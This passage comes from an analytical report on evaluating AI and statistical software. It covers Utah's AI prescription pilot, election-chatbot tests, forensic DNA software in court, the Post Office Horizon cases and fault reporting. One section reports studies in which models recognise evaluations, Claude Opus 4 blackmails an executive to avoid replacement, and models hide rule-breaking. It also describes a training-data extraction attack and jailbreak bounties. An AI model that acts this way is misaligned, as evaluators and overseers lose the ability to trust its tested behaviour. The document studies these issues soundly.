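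The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also pointed out that medical experts had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel it.

The two sides were partly talking about different systems. The state's reply defends Phase 1 well, but the board's argument is strongest against Phase 3, when most patients will get a renewal that no physician has seen. The board had no test results of its own. Its letter is expert opinion about what kinds of harm to look for, and that opinion seems to have had some effect. In early May, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposed asking patients on blood thinners about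 signs of bleeding at every refill, and requiring some of them to see a physician at about day 90. One drug did come off the list, according to the slides for the board.

The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar argument more directly in June, writing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked the board to oppose automation until there is independently validated evidence. It also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This bias could inflate physicians' approval rates even if the physicians had no stake in the company.

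When Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) came out in March, there was no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, along with third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. Validation can confirm whether physicians agreed 91% of the time, but not whether they were right to agree, so the evaluation's value depends largely on whether the evaluators also examine patients' outcomes and the program's interviews.

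In July, Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to automatic refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026). The original 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ran out in late October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes four AI pilots in the state by October, including Doctronic's. Another of the four, from Nolla Health, goes further and writes first-time prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Good results from Doctronic's refills would be almost no evidence about Nolla's software, which comes from another company and does a different job.

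### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

A dispute over voting information was about a smaller difference between the system tested and the system in use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

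Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers send questions to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable because a company can add instructions, web searches and election notices to its consumer website that the developer interface lacks. An up-to-date search matters a great deal when someone asks where to vote next Tuesday.

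The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. That is the right kind of answer because it tests whether the difference matters, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of questions. If the testers had asked 100 questions each way and Claude had got 33 wrong through the developer interface, anything from about 21 to 46 wrong answers on the website would have been statistically indistinguishable from that, so the testers could have missed safeguards that prevented a third of the errors.

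The objection also assumes that voters use the website. Many businesses build their own assistants on the developer interface, and a voter who asks one of those may get the model with few of the website's additions. A test through the developer interface better matches what she uses. AI companies also often publish benchmark scores obtained through such interfaces and seldom warn that the scores may not apply to the website.

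Microsoft replied instead that it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Those improvements might make October's result out of date, but they don't make it wrong about October, when people were already using Copilot to decide how and where to vote.

### Results that go out of date

Even if the system tested is the one people use, it may change after the test. OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its checks before release had not specifically tracked this behaviour. Even an accurate test of ChatGPT's advice to anxious patients on April 24 would have covered a model that OpenAI changed the next day while keeping the product's name.

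Small risks from updates add up. In the earlier example, a tool's chance of having a serious fault fell from 30% to 8% when it survived strong testing. Suppose its vendor then updates it every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. After a year, the chance that the tool has one is back up to about 28%, so the testing has lost nearly all its value.

A system can also become less reliable without being modified, because the people it serves change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the program had begun to give false alarms. Utah's program could have a milder version of this problem once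 people other than early volunteers start using it.

Human review can also change without anyone noticing. A physician may read each renewal closely when she checks ten a day, but less closely when she has to check 200 or has seen the program be right 500 times in a row. Her review would still have the same name in the contract, but it would catch fewer errors.

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, suggest attaching validity conditions to audit findings, so that a finding lapses when any of its conditions fails, however recent it is. This is better than a fixed expiry date, which would leave a finding in force after a complete change of model and end it after a year without changes. For Utah, the conditions on the 91% agreement rate might include the model, the threshold for passing a case to a physician, the drug list and the questions the program asks. The state's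 changes in May would already have broken two of these conditions. The changes probably made the program safer, but the published rate describes the program before they were made.

The main objection is the cost of retesting. If every small update invalidates all earlier findings, vendors will either stop fixing things or ignore the rule. One answer is to decide beforehand which changes invalidate earlier findings. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices that use AI. Their makers can get advance approval for a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Vendors can also rerun old attacks automatically after each update. This is cheap and shows whether old faults have returned, but it can't show whether the update has introduced new ones.

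A buyer can also ask for a fixed version of the model. The system in use then keeps matching the one tested, but the buyer misses improvements, and vendors eventually retire old versions. At the very least, a contract could require the vendor to announce every change, because buyers who don't know about an update can't tell that their test evidence no longer applies. TechTarget quotes the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who worries that vendors may alter a tool substantially after adoption with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

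### Models that recognise a test

A system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use, even when the version, settings and safeguards all match. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this. Language models can learn to do it without anyone intending it, since their training data contains a lot of writing about AI tests.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. That model is now old, and Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it had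 become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it could discover that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so something else about those runs could explain part of the difference.

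In a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding from the user that they had broken a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the team found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, while its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

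A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and behave well during it, because the test is then less likely to expose faults. Suppose testers have an 80% chance of exposing a fault when the model behaves normally. If the model recognises three out of four rounds of testing and behaves perfectly in those, their chance falls to 20%. In the earlier example, surviving the test would then lower the chance of a fault from 30% to 26%, but the testers would think it had fallen to 8%. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it for the same reason every time.

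A model's ability to recognise a test matters most for behaviour it can change, such as flattering a patient, hiding a mistake or ignoring a rule to finish a job. It matters less for a fault such as being unable to detect a small tumour, which a program won't do any better because the scan is part of a test. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. If it treats an outlandish scenario as fiction, it may play along and do something it wouldn't do to a real person, so a failure in an obviously artificial test needs checking in a realistic one.

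Testers can make their cases look more like ordinary use, for instance by starting from real conversations with the names removed. Those with access to a model's internals can try to suppress internal signals that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. The surest approach is to watch the system in real use. Utah's gradual rollout has an advantage over any benchmark here, because the patients in Phase 1 are real and their requests look just like those that will arrive in Phase 3. The program has no obvious way to detect whether a physician will check its answer, as long as Doctronic doesn't tell it.

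## Testing in the individual case: AI evidence in court

Even a test of exactly the right version of the software only measures how it performs across many cases. A hospital can accept this because it treats many patients and wants to limit the total harm, but a criminal court has to decide whether the software was right about the one person on trial.

### What a good average leaves open

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical program that analyses DNA mixtures, samples containing DNA from more than one person. The program is always right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. If the defendant's sample is in that 1%, the program will get it wrong despite its high average accuracy.

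Software errors tend to cluster in difficult conditions, such as a mixture of five people's DNA, or a gunshot detector installed next to a building site. Jurors who knew only the program's average accuracy could reasonably think it had a 99% chance of being right. But if someone discovers that the program fails on five-person mixtures, and the defendant's sample is one of those, jurors can no longer rely on the 99% figure in his case. Abebe and colleagues point out that in the American system only defence lawyers have a duty to look for reasons the average might not apply.

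Legal scholars call the step from a group's statistics to a conclusion about one member "group to individual" inference, or G2i. This step is difficult partly because every sample belongs to many groups. A program might be wrong on 0.5% of two-person mixtures and 4% of very small samples, and the defendant's sample might belong to both groups. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that it limits the value of statistical models in court, while Edward Cheng thinks courts can choose between groups much as statisticians choose between models.

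An error rate also differs from the chance that a particular match is wrong. Say two people left DNA on a door handle, and the police compare it with samples from all 1,000 people who work in the building. A program that wrongly matches 1% of innocent people will produce about ten false matches and two true ones, so most of the people it matches will be innocent. Jurors who hear only that the program is 99% accurate could easily believe that most of them are guilty.

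### Robust adversarial testing

Abebe and colleagues propose a method, robust adversarial testing, that lets the defence test a program on inputs like those in the defendant's case. The tool, A, takes an input and gives an output. For a DNA program, the output is a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable the crime-scene DNA would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if a random, unrelated person had. The defence then takes three steps:

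1. **It settles what data to draw on.** Ideally this would be every possible input with the right answer attached. In practice it is the samples from existing validation studies, including a public collection of several hundred mixtures from two, three or four people.
2. **It chooses a family of distributions, F.** Each distribution, Q, is a type of input that resembles the defendant's in some way, such as mixtures with about the same amount of DNA.
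3. **It chooses a check.** The check looks at the tool's performance on one distribution and returns "pass" or "fail". It might require, for instance, that the program wrongly link fewer than 1% of innocent people to a sample.

The tool passes only if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F, so good results on some Q can't make up for a failure on another.

In the DNA example, the defendant's sample probably came from two people, contained 100 to 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), and had between two and four times as much DNA from one person as from the other. A laboratory analysed it on a certain manufacturer's equipment. The family has three distributions, one for each feature. The test results in the table are invented.

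| Two-person mixtures with | Comparisons with innocent people | Wrong matches | Result at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁: 100–200 picograms of DNA | 2,000 | 6 (0.3%) | Pass |
| Q₂: the same manufacturer's equipment | 2,000 | 8 (0.4%) | Pass |
| Q₃: a ratio between 2:1 and 4:1 | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | Fail |

A published study might put the program's error rate at 0.5% across all kinds of mixture, but the defence can now show that the rate is six times higher for mixtures as uneven as the one in this case. The method first searches for conditions in which the program is weak and then measures how often the program fails in them, so it avoids the main weakness of a collection of clever attacks.

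Even if the program had passed all three tests, it could still be wrong about this defendant. His sample has all three features, but each distribution guarantees only one. If samples with all three make up 0.5% of each distribution, the program could get every one of them wrong and still pass. This is the 99% problem on a smaller scale. The defence can reduce it by testing on samples that share several features with the defendant's, if enough exist.

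### How far the defence can narrow the test

Usually too few samples match. If a database has 600 mixtures and each feature the defence adds halves the number that match, five features leave only about 19. Even a perfect record on 19 independent samples would be consistent with an error rate of almost 15%. Abebe and colleagues say a program should fail the check when there are too few samples for a confident estimate, and that a lack of suitable data may show that nobody has tested it properly. An accurate program can therefore fail for lack of testing. That seems right when the prosecution wants to use the program to send someone to prison, since the prosecution and the vendor are better placed than the defendant to pay for more tests.

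A large family of distributions causes a different problem. Scientists at NIST have listed more than 20 factors that affect how well these programs work, and 20 factors make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. With that many tests, a sound program will fail some by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Abebe and colleagues accept that a family that is too large or too specific would rule out all statistical software, but they don't say how large is too large. Requiring the defence to name its distributions before seeing any results would help.

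The defence could also cheat by choosing only inputs on which it knows the program fails. Under the law of evidence, a judge can exclude tests that have nothing to do with the case. But American courts count evidence as relevant if it makes an important fact even slightly more or less probable, so many slanted tests would still be allowed. The method doesn't settle disputes over the defence's choices, so in practice a judge would have to, often with less statistical training than the witnesses on either side.

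Sometimes the defence can't find a sensible check. Abebe and colleagues give the example of a program that rates people's "latent criminality" from pictures of their faces. No scientific community has an accepted way to measure success at this task, so the defence can attack the whole idea of the program without testing it.

### Software that interprets DNA mixtures

Programs that calculate likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures are already common. The makers of STRmix, a leading program, say laboratories have used it in more than 220,000 cases worldwide. New York City used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in over 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017.

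The published evidence for these programs comes largely from the people who make them. NIST's review listed eight validation studies of TrueAllele, another leading program. Mark Perlin, the chief executive of the company that sells it, was an author of seven, and the eighth included thanks to him and two of his employees for their guidance. The results may still be correct, and a developer may well run the program more competently than an outsider would. But some vendors have refused to license their software to academics who wanted to test it, while telling judges that it has passed peer review. Independent studies would not be a complete answer either, because the samples researchers chose might not resemble a given defendant's.

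In 2016 two leading DNA analysis programs reached different conclusions about the same sample in the case of Nicholas Hillary, who was tried in New York for the murder of a 12-year-old boy. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix's pointed towards Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and he later acquitted Hillary. Running two programs on one sample can expose a problem even when nobody knows the right answer. If the court had seen only the STRmix result, nobody would have known how much it depended on the choice of program. Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, since they may share a mistaken assumption.

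### Reading the code and running the program

Many defence lawyers ask for a program's source code. Reading it can show whether the program carries out the method its makers describe, and can reveal mistakes that testing would probably miss. When Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, got access to the code of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool in 2016, he found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without any warning to the user.

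But Abebe and colleagues argue that reading a program's source code reveals little about how often the program is wrong. A program can correctly implement a formula that suits two-person DNA mixtures but not five-person ones. To learn its error rate, someone has to run it on samples with known answers. Source code is even less informative for a machine-learning system, because the system's behavior depends mostly on numbers it learned in training.

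Reading code also takes a long time. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and in a New Jersey case its maker argued that a review would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. In 2021 the appeals court still required the prosecution to give the defence access, under an order protecting the company's secrets. The company had at first wanted defence experts to read the code on an iPad and take notes with pen and paper. Like auditors with limited access, lawyers who win the right to inspect a program may still be unable to do anything useful with it. A copy they can run is usually more useful than one they can only read, and having both is better because they can use the code to explain failures found in testing.

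### Daubert and Frye

Before a jury hears an expert's evidence, an American judge has to decide whether it is sound enough to admit. Courts in some states follow *Frye*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, and ask whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, or something close to it. *Daubert* encourages judges to consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

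Both tests allow the mistake in the 99% example. A method can be generally accepted and have a low average error rate without working on the defendant's kind of sample. Rule 702, which now governs expert evidence in federal courts, also requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. Robust adversarial testing is one way to check this. But the standards for admission are fairly lenient, appeals courts seldom overrule trial judges on them, and critics have long complained that judges admit weak forensic science in criminal trials.

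Judges can test AI evidence well when an expert has to defend the software in person. Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) compiled for its May meeting describe a 2024 New York case in which an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot. He couldn't recall what he had asked it or say what sources it had used. The court then ran a small adversarial test of its own, which needed no budget. It asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

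### Rule 707

The rules are less clear when the witness presenting the output is not an expert. A police officer who knows only which button to press might testify that a face-matching program identified the defendant. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a paper in which Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example. No rule squarely stops an officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

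According to the National Law Review, proposals emerged in November 2024 for a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would require software output to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert evidence coming from a person. A draft note to guide judges listed as a factor whether opponents and independent researchers had enough access to the program to allow "adversarial scrutiny". In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a version for comment, which happened that August. The published note omitted the factor about access, but still called for judges to consider whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances like those of the case.

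The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, then declined to send the rule forward at its meeting on May 7, 2026. The report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) sets out a stricter revised draft, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and could use other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

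The revised note restores the idea of access, though not the phrase "adversarial scrutiny". Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to it, for example through "meaningfully available research licenses". These are good questions, but they are only considerations in a note, so a judge could find that the defence had no access at all and still admit the evidence.

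The note also says that courts should generally exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reaches its results. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing that validation studies found few errors. This is sensible as long as judges insist that those studies used cases like the one before them. Otherwise courts would again be relying on a low average error rate instead of evidence about one person.

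### Arguments over the rule

In May 2025, the Justice Department's representative cast the only vote against publishing the proposal. The department's prosecutors offer much of the evidence the rule would make harder to admit. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the groups most worried about defendants, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases, and the New York City Bar Association agreed. Others replied that there was not yet a problem to solve.

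The published rule exempted "simple scientific instruments". The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that courts could apply this exemption consistently, noting the vast difference between a mercury thermometer and a Google Maps result. The revised draft drops it and exempts only facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof.

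Business groups were also wary of the proposed rule. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporate defendants, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. A company facing a damages claim prepared by a chatbot has much the same worry as a defendant identified by a face match. The committee partly concedes the point in its revised note. Even if an expert persuades the judge that a system is reliable, the jury might see only its output, so the note suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes.

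The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Bar Association, however, called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

Bellin would use the law of hearsay instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, subject to many exceptions, and he would extend this rule to what an AI told them. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because its remedy is to bring the absent speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the hearsay exceptions are surprisingly good at picking out the evidence that deserves to be heard. His proposal would keep out the officer's ChatGPT verdict, but it's less obvious that rules developed for human speakers would let a judge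 determine whether a DNA program works on five-person mixtures.

No version of proposed Rule 707 is close to taking effect. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years away. The committee had put off action while it studied a survey of judges and organised a symposium of litigators and technology experts, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026). It opened its next meeting, in Boston on October 15, with a panel about deepfakes, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not apply to most DNA software, which usually reaches court with an expert and so already falls under Rule 702.

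### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The Post Office cases in Britain show what can happen when courts presume that software works. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that did not use AI, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

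Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical and thought that most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by incorrect data. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could produce such evidence, but the evidence of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was mostly in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. She therefore had to point to a fault before she could get the records she needed to prove it.

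Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, came closer than most to overcoming this. She had a computer expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. They argued that a trial without the data would be unfair, but the trial went ahead. Weeks before it began in October 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that altered branch balances and noted that it might affect cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The defence didn't hear about the bug. The jury convicted Misra of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing" bandwagon.

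He was treating the verdict as a test that Horizon had passed. Horizon had apparently survived hundreds of court cases by then, but these weren't independent tests, because the defendants all lacked the same records. Many pleaded guilty without any test of Horizon, and the Post Office told some defendants that nobody else was having problems.

Horizon's faults came out in court only after 555 claimants sued the Post Office together and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of the system had not been at all robust, that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to overturn most of the remaining convictions at once.

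Reform of the presumption that computers work correctly has been much slower. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs, changes and security failings. The group included Bev Littlewood, whose work on aircraft software showed how hard it is to prove high reliability. The Ministry of Justice did not ask for views on changing the law until January 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not things like text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings. When its call for evidence closed that April, courts were still applying the presumption.

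Simply restoring the old requirement might not help much. Before 2000, prosecutors could often satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, and a Post Office manager would no doubt have signed one for Horizon. The 2020 proposal is better because it would give the defendant something to test.

### Rights that cost money to use

The right to challenge evidence may seem of little use to a defendant who can't pay an expert. In 2007, Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, couldn't afford a lawyer, so he defended himself against a Post Office claim over a shortfall of about £26,000. He had the right to challenge Horizon's figures, but he lost, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

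American defendants have similar difficulties. The Supreme Court has held that a poor defendant facing the death penalty may be entitled to a psychiatrist at public expense, but Abebe and colleagues say it is unclear how far this extends to other experts. The people who know a program best usually work for its vendor, whose main customers are police forces and prosecutors. A lawyer who can't get one of them to explain the program's weaknesses has to find an academic who has the right knowledge and is available.

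Draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, may put a similar burden on defendants. A party who says that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The committee reasonably worries that anyone could otherwise force an expensive inquiry just by alleging a deepfake. But the evidence it suggests includes oddities in a file's metadata and gaps in the record of who handled it, and many defendants would need an expert to find those. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 had seen anyone challenge a recording as a deepfake. Fakes may be rare in court, or few people may be able to challenge them.

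So the objection is right about a defendant who has to do everything alone, but it is weaker where defendants can share the work. If a thorough test of New York's DNA program had cost $50,000, no single public defender would have wanted to pay for it, but spread over 1,300 cases it would have come to less than $40 each. Abebe and colleagues suggest that scientists write general statements about each program's known weaknesses that any lawyer can file, and build tools that let lawyers enter the features of a client's sample. They also want governments to fund technical staff in public defenders' offices, like those in the Digital Forensics Unit at New York's Legal Aid Society. The subpostmasters finally succeeded by pooling their cases, although legal and funding costs took about £46 million of their £57.75 million settlement.

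Sharing works only if findings from one case can be used in others. Court orders that protect a vendor's secrets may stop an expert from telling other defendants what she found. Prosecutors can also withdraw a program's output when they face a well-prepared opponent and keep using the program against everyone else. Its record in court would then make it look much more reliable than it is, because judges would rule mainly on the weaker challenges.

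Putting the burden on the party that offers the evidence helps even a defendant with no money. Under the revised Rule 707, the prosecution would have to find the expert and show that someone had validated the program in similar circumstances. If it couldn't, it would not be able to use the evidence. A defence lawyer would still cross-examine that expert better with advice from one of her own, but she wouldn't need to know how to run the tests to ask which test samples resembled her client's.

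Neither approach does much to get the software tested sooner. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, and a defendant jailed awaiting trial may accept a short sentence long before anyone tests the software. Abebe and colleagues therefore want testing to begin during plea negotiations. Prosecutors could make this easier by including the program's error rate on samples like the defendant's with the plea offer, so that his lawyer could see how strong the evidence was before advising him to accept.

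## What happens after faults are found

Disclosing an error rate with a plea offer might help one defendant, but the software will make the same mistake in the next case unless someone repairs it or stops using it. Uptake is what developers, deployers and the public do in response to findings. Premise 4 depends on uptake, because a fault that testers find but nobody repairs harms people just as an undiscovered one would.

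### From a report to a repair

Complete uptake has six steps:

1. Somebody reports the fault to a person who can act on it, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The developer or an independent party confirms that the fault is real and works out how far it extends.
3. The developer repairs the cause.
4. Testers try the repaired system on new cases and check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.
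5. The developer or the testers tell the people who may have been affected what was wrong and what has changed.
6. The deployer limits or stops use if the fault is serious and the repair is late or doesn't work.

Institutions often have to restrict use of a faulty system before its vendor has investigated. For example, a hospital that learns its dosing calculator can confuse micrograms with milligrams should stop using it for the affected drugs the same day.

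The third step is the easiest to fake, even by accident. Suppose testers send a vendor 20 prompts that make a benefits chatbot wrongly tell parents of disabled children that they can't claim. The quickest fix is to add a rule that recognises those prompts and supplies the right answer. The vendor reruns the prompts, gets correct answers and closes the report. Parents who word the question differently still get the wrong answer, and the original 20 prompts can no longer reveal the fault.

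Testers can check whether a vendor patched only the examples it saw by sending it some of their prompts and keeping the rest for the retest. If it did, most of the withheld prompts will still fail. But a clean retest on 20 fresh prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% on such questions, so a serious fault needs a retest with more prompts.

When a confirmed fault stays unrepaired, users have reason to trust the system less than they did before anyone tested it. The chance of a serious fault has risen from 30% to 100%, and the delay suggests that the vendor is careless. Suppose half of all vendors are careful and leave 5% of confirmed serious faults unrepaired after three months, while the other half are careless and leave 60%. A vendor that has left such a fault unrepaired for three months then has about a 92% chance of being careless, which matters for the faults nobody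 has reported yet. This is why Doctronic's closing of Mindgard's complaints was worth noting, and why Longino asks that a community's beliefs change in response to its critics.

Publishing an unrepaired fault can still make people safer. If staff on a ward know that their dosing calculator gets certain calculations wrong, they can do those by hand. They then trust the calculator less and rely on it only where that is reasonable.

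### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

Computer security has had a routine for handling newly found faults for decades. The finder tells the vendor privately, gives it a fixed time to fix the problem, often 90 days, and then publishes. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues followed this routine after discovering that ChatGPT would eventually print passages from its training data, including people's contact details, if told to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later. They also warned that blocking such requests would stop their attack without fixing the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorised the data and could be made to release it.

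Most people who find a fault in an AI system have no established routine to follow. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three remedies. The first is a standard flaw report that records the system's version, when the fault appeared, how to reproduce it, which policy or expectation it violates, and how severe and common it seems to be. The second is for companies to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, including bias and dangerous advice as well as security holes. The third is a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it concerns, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, and because hospitals and agencies build products on models they don't control.

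The form would solve some recurring problems with tests of AI systems. Mindgard and Doctronic would have had less to argue about if both had been required to name the exact system. A field for how often the fault appeared would help a vendor that can't reproduce it. But a company with a billion users could still receive far more reports than it has people to investigate, many of them written by AI.

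Companies and governments have since adopted parts of this. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological or other weapons. OpenAI's participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. A doctor who found that a chatbot underestimates asthma attacks could not have claimed either reward. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and lets the public report them too. But the law is about catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover a program that wrongly stops people's benefits. Neither the rewards nor the law provides the shared centre that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

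### Naming the companies

Public embarrassment is an older way to get a fault repaired. In 2018, the Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. All three programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but the two worst were wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women. The study named the companies as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++.

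Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The follow-up also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program was wrong on 31% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, was wrong on 22.5%.

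This is good historical evidence that naming companies can lead to repairs, but it wasn't an experiment. The first round didn't measure Amazon or Kairos, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers would probably use again. Still, the size and timing of the changes strongly suggest that the publicity contributed to them.

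The three companies also had unusually strong reasons to respond. Their customers could go elsewhere, whereas a claimant can't take her case to a rival benefits agency. The companies could replace the program for everyone at once, and a single number showed how far behind they were.

### New York's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that used Microsoft's AI service. On March 29, 2024, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, shops they could refuse cash, and landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

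Four days later, Mayor Eric Adams said New York City's chatbot would stay online while his staff fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a more prominent notice telling users to double-check the chatbot's answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether she could use it for professional business advice.

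The notice was better than nothing, but it left users to check the chatbot's answers when they had come because they didn't know the rules. Weeks earlier, the city's commissioner for small business had told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust", and that government must not lose that trust "even one time".

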